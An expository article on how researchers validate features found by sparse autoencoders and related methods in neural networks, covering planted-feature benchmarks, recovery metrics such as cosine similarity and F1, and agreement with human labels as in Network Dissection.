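# How features found in neural networks are validated: against ground truth or against other model measures

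## What is a learned feature, and what would it take to check one?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the weights that govern each step, but nobody specifies what the numbers in between stand for. Much interpretability research tries to work this out by looking for features, which are properties that the network represents somewhere in its internal activity, such as "this text is about baseball" or "this word is a verb". Current methods produce tens of thousands of candidate features. Checking whether a candidate is genuine is harder than producing it, partly because "genuine" can mean several things.

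### Directions, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). A list of d numbers is a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space. One candidate for a feature is a neuron, a single number in this list. Early work on image networks suggested that some neurons respond to one attribute, such as red or a vertical edge. But many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity.

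Most current work takes a feature to be a direction in activation space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the linear representation hypothesis behind this choice. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction φ. The projection φᵀh of an activation h onto φ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h shifts the network's behaviour to match. The survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation, since some concepts seem to occupy several interacting dimensions rather than one.

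A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to encode m features in d dimensions, with m much larger than d. A reading along one direction then picks up a little of the others, but this interference stays small as long as few features are present at once. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since each neuron would contribute to many feature directions. It remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features.

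The sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a second, much shallower network, which a researcher trains on the activations of the first. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an encoder maps an activation x to a longer list z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

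Here f is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of z is a latent. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, and that column is the direction the latent contributes to the reconstruction. Training minimises, on average over many activations, the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty, the sum of the latents' sizes multiplied by a weight λ, which pushes most latents to zero. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the count's slope is zero almost everywhere, so training could not use it. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents. Korznikov and colleagues ran their main experiments on the small language model Gemma-2-2B, using an autoencoder with 32 latents for every dimension of the activation, 73,728 in all.

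The usual summary of how well the reconstruction works is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. Good reconstruction is hard at scale. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from 16 million latents. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

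Sharkey and colleagues call these units "latents" because "feature" already has too many senses. Using a separate word also avoids assuming that every latent is a feature. The loss has no term for meaning or for what the network does next, so a researcher has to find out afterwards whether a given latent is a feature.

Research on feature validation also often uses probes and written feature descriptions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations or latents. A written feature description is a phrase or sentence, written by a person or a language model, describing the kind of input that activates a latent.

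### Four claims about one latent

"This latent is a baseball feature" can mean four things: the latent tracks a property of the input (the tracking claim), its description names that property correctly (the description claim), its direction is a unit of the network rather than a by-product of the decomposition (the unit claim), or the network uses that direction (the use claim).

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" both for an internal component, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment, which makes the two easy to confuse. Philosophers call the component the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. A study can be right about one and wrong about the other.

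Evidence for tracking is association. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures it as mutual information, H(X) − H(X|Y), which is the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. To estimate it, a researcher needs inputs whose properties were established without looking at the latent, including many inputs that lack the property. This test is easy to pass, since almost anything carries some information about almost anything else. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the printing factory, though a person navigating with the map uses only the information about the streets.

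Checking whether a latent's description is correct requires inputs that distinguish it from other plausible descriptions. Suppose a latent described as "coffee" also fires on coffins, as in the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026). The latent may reliably track something, perhaps a string of letters, even though the description is wrong. A test set with many texts about coffee and none about coffins would not reveal the mistake.

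The unit claim is the hardest to support, because different sets of directions can rebuild the same activations. Suppose a network has one direction for red things, (1, 0), and another for square things, (0, 1), so that a red square produces the activation (1, 1). Latents for "red" and "square" rebuild this activation exactly, with a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent along the diagonal does too, with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. If red squares are common and the autoencoder has a latent to spare, the loss is lower with a "red square" latent, even though the network represents a red square only as the sum of red and square. Sharkey and colleagues give such composition as one reason to doubt that sparser decompositions are more interpretable.

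To support the unit claim directly, we would have to compare the learned features with the directions the network actually has, which is possible only where somebody put those directions there. The alternative is to prove identifiability, meaning that training must recover the original directions, up to their order and scale. Classical proofs of this kind require the directions to be close enough to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think activations in large language models probably fail that condition.

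Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct decomposition. A larger autoencoder often splits one latent into several finer ones, which researchers tend to treat as a defect. Biologists, however, study both organs and cells without asking which is the real level. On this view, a decomposition is better or worse for a purpose, such as predicting or controlling the network, and there may be no answer to whether the strong form of the unit claim is true. The objection is weaker for an artificial test, where the units exist because an experimenter made them.

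Showing that a network uses a feature requires intervening on it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a general problem for probing: a probe can find information in activity that plays no part in what the network does later. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request. An activation might predict refusal only because another concept in an earlier layer causes both. If replacing the activation changes the refusal rate, then it affects refusal on the tested prompts, but this doesn't show that it is the refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new ways of tricking the model.

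Barez and colleagues divide the evidence that a network uses a feature into necessity (removing the feature removes the behaviour), sufficiency (activating it alone produces the behaviour) and specificity (the effect matches the concept and does not extend to others). A latent that passes all three tests may still not be one of the network's own units, because pushing activations along any direction that overlaps with a real unit's direction will have some of the same effects.

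### Where the reference comes from

Every check compares something about a latent with a reference. The experimenter can create the reference, for example by generating artificial activations from chosen directions. The reference can also be labels on the inputs, such as the topics that editors assign to news stories, or what the network outputs after someone changes a latent. Or it can be another model's output, such as a language model's grade or the latents of a second autoencoder.

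The central distinction in this subject is between the last source, another model's output, and the others. An answer fixed by construction, labels or behaviour stays the same whatever the method under test returns, so it can serve as ground truth. Another model's output may be wrong for the same reasons as the method. Behaviour can serve as ground truth even though it also comes from a model, because the use claim is about what this network does, and the network's output is therefore the fact in dispute.

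Labels that are ground truth for a claim about the input may not be ground truth for a claim about the network, because the network can misrepresent the input. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines the language model BERT rejecting the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it processes "waltzes" as a verb. A verb latent that fired on "waltzes" would be wrong according to a grammarian's labels, but it would accurately indicate how the network processed the word. Harding makes the possibility of such misrepresentation one of three criteria for representing a property, alongside information and use.

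Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so, as Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the field relies on proxy measures. The main checks make the following comparisons.

| Check | Comparison | Source of the reference | Claims it can bear on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of planted features | Latents against directions built into artificial data | Construction | Tracking and unit, for the artificial data |
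| Label agreement | Firing of a latent against labels on inputs | Labels | Tracking, description |
| Ablation and steering | Network output with and without a change to the latent | Behaviour | Use, and description if the effect fits it |
| Explained variance | Reconstruction against original activation | Model output | Unit, chiefly when the score is low |
| Automated interpretability score | A language model's predictions from a description against actual firing | Model output | Description |
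| Agreement between runs | Latents from one training run against those from another | Model output | Unit, weakly |
| Random baseline | Score after training against score with learning replaced by chance | Model output | None directly; it tests the other scores |

In practice, many checks mix different kinds of evidence. When a language model writes the topic labels, a check against them is partly a comparison between two models, and any confusion the models share will count as agreement. The same happens when a language model judges whether steered text is "about baseball". Spurious correlation removal, one of the benchmarks that Chanin audits, combines labels, a probe and ablation. Researchers train the probe on deliberately biased data (all the doctors are men, for instance), ablate the latents most associated with gender, and measure how much of the probe's bias disappears. The labels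 are independent of the autoencoder, but the test measures a change in the probe's output rather than the network's. The result is therefore evidence about what the latents track, but it doesn't show whether the network uses them.

A check is circular to the extent that its reference depends on the method or assumption being tested. Explained variance, for example, depends on the method because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, so a high score mainly shows that training worked. Using that score to prove that the latents are the network's own units is severely circular, but using it to show only that they preserve most of the activation is not circular at all.

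A test's dependence on an assumption is easier to miss. Experimenters who plant features usually plant sparse, linear directions, because the superposition hypothesis predicts them. These features are known independently of any particular autoencoder, so the test can show that a method fails to find them. But it can't show that real networks store features in this form, because the artificial data already assume it.

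Circularity also weakens good results as evidence more than bad ones. If an autoencoder reconstructs activations poorly, that counts against it however closely the test follows from the method, because it was trained to reconstruct them.

### A worked example

Take 1,000 news texts, of which 50 carry the label "baseball" from human editors. A latent fires on 40 of the 1,000, and 30 texts are in both groups. Precision is the share of firings that the label confirms, 30/40 = 0.75. Recall is the share of baseball texts on which the latent fires, 30/50 = 0.60. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high:

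F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

Plain accuracy would overstate how well the latent matches the label. The two agree on 970 texts (the 30 in both groups and the 940 in neither), but a latent that never fired would agree with the label on 950.

The result is strong evidence that the latent tracks baseball. If its 40 firings were random, about 2 would fall on the 50 baseball texts, but 30 do. Knowing whether the latent fires removes roughly 40% of the uncertainty about the label, as measured by mutual information. The exact property it tracks is still unclear. The latent may respond to something narrower than baseball, which would explain the 20 baseball texts it misses. Or a more specific latent may fire on some of those texts in its place, a failure called absorption. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that stays at zero on "short" because a latent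 for that one word fires instead. These results also depend on the cut-off chosen for "firing", and a stricter one would usually raise precision and lower recall.

The description claim could still be false. Suppose that 42 of the texts contain the word "inning" or "innings", and that the latent fires on 39 of them. As a detector of those words, the latent has a precision of 0.98, a recall of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.95. The 10 firings outside the baseball label might all be cricket reports, and the 20 misses might be stories about players' contracts. "Baseball" would then be the wrong description, though a reasonable guess, and people would discover the error only if they thought of the alternative description and tested it.

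The numbers provide very little evidence about the unit claim. They depend only on when the latent fires, so any other direction that fired at the same times would have the same F1. A larger autoencoder might replace this latent with one for match reports and another for contracts, each with lower recall against "baseball". The drop in score would not show that the network lacks those finer units.

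The claim that the network uses this latent has not been tested, because nobody has changed anything in the network. Its outputs might depend on this latent, on another direction that carries the same information, or on neither. Setting the latent to zero and checking whether the network still completes sentences about baseball correctly would begin to separate these possibilities, which collecting more labels would not do.

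## Do the methods find features whose true form is known by construction?

Researchers can test the unit claim directly only where they already know the true directions. Most generate artificial activations from directions they chose. A newer approach is to train a real language model whose design fixes what its units are. In both cases, they train an autoencoder on the activations alone and measure how close its latents come to the true directions.

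### How to plant features and score their recovery

To make artificial activations, the experimenter first draws m directions at random, f₁ to f_m, each of length 1. The space has fewer than m dimensions, so the directions overlap, as the superposition hypothesis says they do in real networks. For each activation, a random draw decides which features fire, usually only a few, and another draw gives each of those a strength. The activation is the sum

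x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

where bᵢ is 1 if feature i fires and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. Take three features in two dimensions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If (1, 0) fires with strength 2 and (0.6, 0.8) with strength 1, the activation is (2.6, 0.8). The autoencoder receives only those two numbers, along with many other activations made the same way. The experimenter keeps the directions and a record of what fired, and can score the latents against both.

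The usual score for directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. For each true feature, the experimenter looks for the latent whose decoder direction dⱼ is most similar:

recovery(fᵢ) = maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

The mean max cosine similarity is the average, over all true features, of each feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent. Some studies instead count the features whose highest similarity passes a cut-off, such as 0.8 or 0.95. Even random directions score above zero on the average, because among thousands of latents some will lie near a true feature by chance. With 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, random directions would score about 0.35.

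Mean max cosine similarity also allows one latent to be the best match for several features, and it ignores spare copies of a latent. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) uses the one-to-one pairing of latents and features with the highest total similarity, and averages the absolute cosine over the pairs. With L latents and N features there are min(L, N) pairs, so an autoencoder with fewer latents than features is not penalized for the features it leaves out.

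For firing, F1 works as it did in the baseball example, with the record of what fired taking the place of the editors' labels.

### Perfect reconstruction from the wrong directions

Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they always fire together with equal strength. Every activation then lies on the diagonal, at points such as (1, 1) and (2, 2). A single latent along (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs all of them perfectly, whereas the true features would need two active latents, so training for sparsity favours the single latent. Its cosine similarity with each true feature is only 0.71, but its F1 score for each is 1 because it fires exactly when they do.

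This case is a little unfair, because no method could separate two features that the data don't distinguish. But the same thing can happen when the data do distinguish them. Let (1, 0) stand for "dog" and (0, 1) for "poodle", and suppose that half of the dogs are poodles. The activations are (1, 0) for other dogs and (1, 1) for poodles. As with the red square earlier, a latent along the diagonal can replace the poodle latent, which keeps the reconstruction perfect and lowers the sparsity penalty.

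The dog latent now stays at zero on poodles, which is a case of absorption. Its cosine with the true dog direction is 1, but it misses half the dogs, so its F1 is 0.67. The diagonal latent detects poodles perfectly, with an F1 of 1, but its cosine with the true poodle direction is 0.71. A researcher who measured only cosine or only F1 would miss one of these errors, and one who measured only explained variance would miss both.

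The preference for the diagonal comes from the training objective. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) describes a proof that when one feature fires only with another, its parent, the best possible pair of directions puts one on the parent and one on the sum of the two. The proof assumes an ideal sparse code for every activation. A real autoencoder has to compute the code in a single step, so it may learn different directions.

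### The first toy results

The first experiment on planted features succeeded. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*, a report from the company Conjecture, generated 256-dimensional activations from 512 feature directions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to fire together. A plain autoencoder with an L1 penalty, the kind described earlier, recovered almost all the true directions, even with up to eight times as many latents as features. This surprised the team, who had thought an autoencoder might well rebuild such data from the wrong directions.

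Recovery was good across an almost tenfold range of the penalty weight λ and poor outside it. When λ was too small, the autoencoder reconstructed the data well but missed the features, so λ could not be chosen by looking for low reconstruction error.

Nobody can measure recovery on a real network, so Sharkey, Braun and Millidge looked for indirect signs that the settings were right, such as the number of latents that never fire and how closely autoencoders of different sizes agreed. These signs pointed to the right settings on the toy data. On a small six-layer language model, the same signs looked so different from those on the toy data that the team could not tell whether the autoencoders had found the model's features. One of the three later suspected that those autoencoders had not trained for long enough. The report also raised the possibility that a real feature is spread over a range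 of directions, in which case there would be no single direction to recover.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Two features per dimension is a mild test. Korznikov and colleagues planted 32 per dimension (3,200 features in 100 dimensions), matching the number of latents per dimension they used on the language model Gemma-2-2B. About 20 features fired at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. These settings were correct, but nobody could know them for a real network.

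They compared four designs. TopK keeps the 20 largest latents for each activation. BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 per activation across a batch, so the number can vary between activations. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka requires the first few latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group, and so on, which encourages general features to come first.

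In the simpler of two tests, every feature fired with the same probability, 1 in 160. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three methods recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to find the directions, so the other failures were not inevitable. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a hard limit leaves less room for alternative solutions, though they did not test this separately. TopK's success is slightly odd because the number of features that fired varied, mostly between about 15 and 25, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, could adjust to that variation.

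The other test made some features much rarer than others, as they seem to be in real networks. The most common fired about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000. The TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of the features, while the other three designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Explained variance did not reflect this difference, since it was about 0.71 for all four.

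These percentages count every feature equally, however rare. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An autoencoder that found only the common features could therefore describe most of a typical activation but would be little use to somebody looking for a rare feature.

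One could also reasonably object that 0.71 is a failure, because the true directions would reconstruct these activations almost perfectly. But that judgement requires knowing how the data were made. Nobody knows the best achievable score on real activations, where some of the variation may be noise or structure that no sparse sum of directions can capture.

Plascencia found that near-perfect reconstruction does not guarantee recovery either. Plascencia planted 256 features in 64 dimensions, with some features firing only alongside a "parent", and used the older design with an L1 penalty. Across 200 training runs, the reconstruction error was a tiny fraction of the variance, but no run recovered all the features. The best setting found only 3.6% of them at a cosine of 0.95 or more. The typical feature's best cosine was between about 0.5 and 0.7, compared with about 0.35 for random directions.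 Training for twice as long made almost no difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it. None of a further 3,300 runs with a more standard training procedure recovered all the features.

But these solutions were not sparse. Between about 75 and 125 latents were active at once, compared with only 4 to 8 true features. More than 64 active latents can easily reconstruct a list of 64 numbers, so the excellent reconstruction is less surprising than it sounds. The autoencoders also learned directions that matched neither the true features nor simple combinations of two, although the theory for two features predicts that they would merge parents with their children.

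### SynthSAEBench: adding hierarchy and correlation

The features in the test by Korznikov and colleagues fire independently, unlike real concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger and more structured test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 fire at a time, and their frequencies fall off the way word frequencies do.

The generator makes features fire together by drawing correlated random numbers, one for each feature. A feature fires if its number passes a threshold, which is higher for rarer features. The generator then applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 trees. A child feature can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Two children of the same parent cannot fire together, and a child fires more strongly when its parent fires more strongly.

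Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training autoencoders with 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features, because they expect real networks to have more features than any autoencoder has latents. Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* page gives the results for autoencoders with an average of 25 active latents, which is about how many of the 4,096 most common features fire at once.

| Design | F1 of firing | MCC | Explained variance |
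|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| Standard L1 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

Matryoshka has the best latents by both F1 and MCC, but three other designs explain more variance. Matching Pursuit has the best reconstruction and the worst F1. The standard design does badly on every measure, so the ranking by latent quality is not simply the reverse of the ranking by reconstruction.

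The benchmark computes Matryoshka's F1 of 0.88 by comparing each latent with the feature nearest to it in direction and averaging over latents. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of features found. Even with a perfect score, Matryoshka would have found only a quarter of them.

Supervised probes do better than the autoencoders on the features that fire most often. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using the record of which features fired as labels, and the probes' average F1 was 0.974. The activations therefore contain the information a linear classifier needs to detect these features, but the autoencoders, which are trained without labels, do not fully separate it.

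The result for Matching Pursuit comes from how it chooses latents. An ordinary autoencoder computes all its latents at once, whereas Matching Pursuit picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. Because the true directions overlap, part of what remains is interference between features. A latent can fit this interference even though the feature it resembles did not fire. Adding that latent improves the reconstruction but gives a less accurate record of which features fired.

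To test this explanation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same, so features overlapped more when there were fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the other designs explained less of the variance, as expected of a harder problem. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that it exploits the noise from superposition, and suggest that other designs with more flexible encoders could do the same. On a real model, without planted features to compare against, the only visible change would have been a better reconstruction.

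The comparison between designs depends on the settings. With 20 active latents instead of 25, BatchTopK's F1 rises from 0.73 to 0.82 and Matryoshka's falls slightly to 0.86, which removes most of Matryoshka's lead. A researcher working on a real model has no record of when the true features fire, so they can't use one to choose between 20 and 25.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last. With 20 active latents, the mean max cosine similarity was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. These results are hard to compare with those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who average over the matched latents, because mean max cosine similarity averages over all the true features, including those that no latent covers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used a modified training loss for Matryoshka and did not test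 plain TopK. Still, the two experiments would lead a reader to choose different designs.

In this run by Korznikov and colleagues, the four designs ranked in the same order on recovery as on explained variance, which ranged from 0.90 for TopK down to 0.77 for Matryoshka. So reconstruction can sometimes show which of several autoencoders recovers features best. It is much less useful for estimating how many features an autoencoder has found, since BatchTopK had an explained variance of 0.80 but an average cosine of only 0.32.

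### A language model with known units

Artificial activations do not come from a network that does anything. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, instead trained a small language model on children's stories and designed it so that its units are known. The model has five layers. Each contains a block of neurons called an MLP, which computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

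The block has 8,192 neurons, and TopK sets all but the K = 8 most active to zero. Each neuron has a row in V_in, which determines the inputs it responds to, and a column in V_out, which is the vector it adds to the output when it fires. The output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activity, which is the kind of sum a sparse autoencoder is supposed to decompose.

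Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina used the middle layer to compare an autoencoder with a transcoder. An autoencoder takes the block's output y and rebuilds it from a few latents. A transcoder also has a few active latents, but it takes the block's input x and uses them to predict y. Leaving out constant terms, the two compute

autoencoder: ŷ = W_dec · TopK(W_enc y)

transcoder: ŷ = W_out · TopK(W_in x)

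The transcoder and the autoencoder both had 8,192 latents with eight active at once, matching the block. The transcoder's output vectors had a mean max cosine similarity of 0.709 with the neurons' true output vectors, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder's. Random directions would score roughly 0.24. The transcoder's prediction error was also lower, at about 1% of the signal, compared with nearly 4% for the autoencoder.

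The autoencoder is the clearest example so far of an accurate, sparse reconstruction whose directions are mostly far from the true ones. It had as many active latents as there were active neurons and lost less than 4% of the signal. Even the transcoder's average cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. These averages give a neuron that fires once in ten thousand words the same weight as a common one, so they may combine good recovery of common neurons with poor recovery of rare ones.

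The comparison could favour the transcoder, because its formula is almost identical to the block's. If W_in and W_out equal V_in and V_out, the transcoder reproduces the block exactly. The autoencoder can also have the right output vectors, but it has to infer which neurons fired using the sum of their outputs, whereas the transcoder can compute this from the input that made them fire.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina answer that the autoencoder's task is easier in another way, since it receives the same vector it has to produce. They also repeated the comparison with designs that no longer match the block, and the transcoder still scored higher, so its advantage does not depend on an exact match. The transcoder scored 0.661 and the autoencoder 0.378 with 4 active latents instead of 8, 0.701 and 0.411 with BatchTopK, and 0.559 and 0.365 with Matryoshka.

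However, these changes only alter which latents stay active. In every version, the transcoder still multiplies the block's input by a matrix, keeps the largest results and multiplies them by another matrix, much as the block does. A stronger test would use a block that computes its output differently, for example through several steps. Until someone runs one, the evidence supports only the conclusion that if a layer works roughly as a transcoder does, learning what it computes recovers its units better than learning to rebuild its output.

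### How far the tests assume their own answer

Finding planted sparse directions cannot show that ordinary networks store features as sparse directions. The same is true of results on the Sparse Transformer, which uses real text but is designed to have this structure.

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show that the results of such tests depend heavily on the structure the experimenter plants. They argue that each autoencoder design can find only concepts arranged in a way that suits its encoder. In one experiment, the concepts were clusters of points on a plane, and a straight line could separate only some of them from the rest. The best latents of ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders detected a separable cluster with an F1 of 1, but never scored above 0.5 on a non-separable one.

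Another experiment used clusters that spread over different numbers of dimensions, from 6 to 126. TopK, which has the same number of active latents for every input, explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when that number exceeded the cluster's dimension. Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder called SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance from a learned point. It scored an F1 of 1 on both separable and non-separable clusters. But they had designed it for clusters with these properties, so its success is weak evidence in the same way as an ordinary autoencoder's success on planted directions. TopK was the best design in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka in those by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, and SpaDE in these.

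One way to reduce this problem is to test a method on data that deliberately break its assumptions. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) tests an autoencoder designed for images, which assumes that concepts tend to persist across neighbouring patches, on artificial data that follow this pattern only loosely. Researchers could also plant different kinds of concept in the data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a form of dictionary learning in which concepts are points instead of directions, and each activation is a weighted average of a few of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to extend their benchmark to other structures, but note that scoring an autoencoder is difficult when a feature is a curved surface with no single direction.

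The SynthSAEBench paper defends its current benchmark mainly as a minimum test. If a design fails when its central assumption is true by construction, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on a real model. The benchmark also addresses a common excuse for poor results on language models, that their features may not be linear. The features in SynthSAEBench are linear, and every design still falls short.

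The argument is sound only if the artificial problem is no harder than the real one. The artificial problem is easier in some ways, because its activations contain no noise and every feature is a fixed direction, but it may be harder because its features may overlap more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure overlap by taking each feature direction's highest absolute cosine similarity with any other and averaging over all directions. This average falls as dimensions are added and rises only slowly with the number of features. Their benchmark has an overlap of about 0.15, which they estimate a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

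Random directions have an overlap of roughly 0.37 by the same measure, both in the test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and in Plascencia's test with 256 features in 64 dimensions. If real features are spread out as evenly as random directions, a large language model should have far less overlap. A failure in 64 or 100 dimensions is therefore weaker evidence about Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, than a failure on SynthSAEBench. But real features could be bunched together in ways that make them harder to separate, and nobody knows how common that is.

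Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer some evidence that their artificial data are realistic, because several patterns known from language models also appear in their benchmark. For example, Matryoshka learns good latents, while Matching Pursuit reconstructs well but learns poor ones. However, researchers found these patterns in language models using the same imperfect measures that planted features are meant to improve on. Chanin also uses the artificial data to audit those measures. Agreement between the benchmark and the language model results therefore doesn't show that both are right about the features.

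Evidence that an artificial result does not carry over to real models can also be weak. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage does not extend to Gemma-2-2B, because TopK autoencoders with some weights frozen at random values scored almost as well on that model as fully trained ones. But they also argue that those scores are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found true features. TopK might therefore have recovered more of Gemma's features than the other designs without this showing in the scores.

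Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina also give evidence that the Sparse Transformer's known units are meaningful features. Part of this evidence is an automated interpretability score. A language model described each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 50% for guessing. They also inspected 20 neurons by hand, and each responded to a recognisable pattern, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

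That score comes from a model, so calling the neurons "ground truth" for human concepts partly relies on the kind of evidence that ground truth is supposed to check. A concept might also be spread over several neurons, and a method that found the concept would then score lower for missing the neurons. Switching neurons off gives better evidence. For 15 of 16 prompts, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina could keep 50 or fewer neurons and set the rest to zero, and the model still gave the expected next word at least 95% of its original probability. This shows that small groups of neurons are enough to produce these predictions, whatever the neurons mean.

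The comparison between transcoders and autoencoders does not depend on the interpretability score. The model's weights fix the output vectors, so the cosine of 0.709 would be the same even if every neuron were meaningless. The score is needed for the stronger claim that a method which recovers these neurons has recovered concepts a person would recognise.

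## What does agreement with labels on the inputs show?

Researchers can often establish what the inputs contain, such as which pixels show a lamp or where a knight stands on a chessboard, even when nobody knows the network's true directions. They can then check whether a latent fires when a given property is present. This tests the tracking claim, and partly the description claim, without assuming anything about how the network stores features. The strength of the evidence depends on where the labels came from. In the main studies, they came from human annotators, rule-based programs, or language models.

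### Regions that people marked in images

The approach predates sparse autoencoders, and researchers first used it on single neurons in image networks. For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts. Annotators had outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel and labelled scenes and textures for whole images. A program generated the colour labels.

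Each unit in these networks has a separate activation for each region of an image, which gives a coarse map of where the unit is active. Bau and colleagues enlarged this map to the size of the image and kept only the places where the activation passed a threshold. They set the threshold for each unit so that it was exceeded at 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. They then compared the remaining area with the annotators' outlines, using intersection over union:

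IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here M_k(x) is the area where unit k is active in image x, L_c(x) is the area labelled with concept c, and the sums run over images. F1 can be calculated from IoU as F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU). For the baseball latent described earlier, 60 texts activated the latent, had the label, or both, and 30 of them did both, so its IoU is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

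A unit counted as a detector if its IoU was above 0.04, which corresponds to an F1 of 0.08. This cut-off is stricter than it sounds because each unit marks so little of the image. If a concept covers 5% of the area, a unit that fired only on that concept would have an IoU of 0.1, and a unit that fired at random would have about 0.005. To reach 0.04, a unit would need about 42% of its active area to lie on the concept. For a concept covering 0.5% of the area, it would need only 8%, and a concept covering more than 12.5% could never have a detector. The cut-off therefore favours some concepts because of their size. Bau and colleagues report that changing it altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

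Human raters also checked the labels. They saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes, the raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the method's labels and 82% of the human-written ones. Broden has too few colour and texture concepts to describe most of the simple patterns that first-layer units respond to. Sometimes the method and the human annotators chose different but plausible labels. For one unit, the annotators wrote "windows" and the method chose "chequered".

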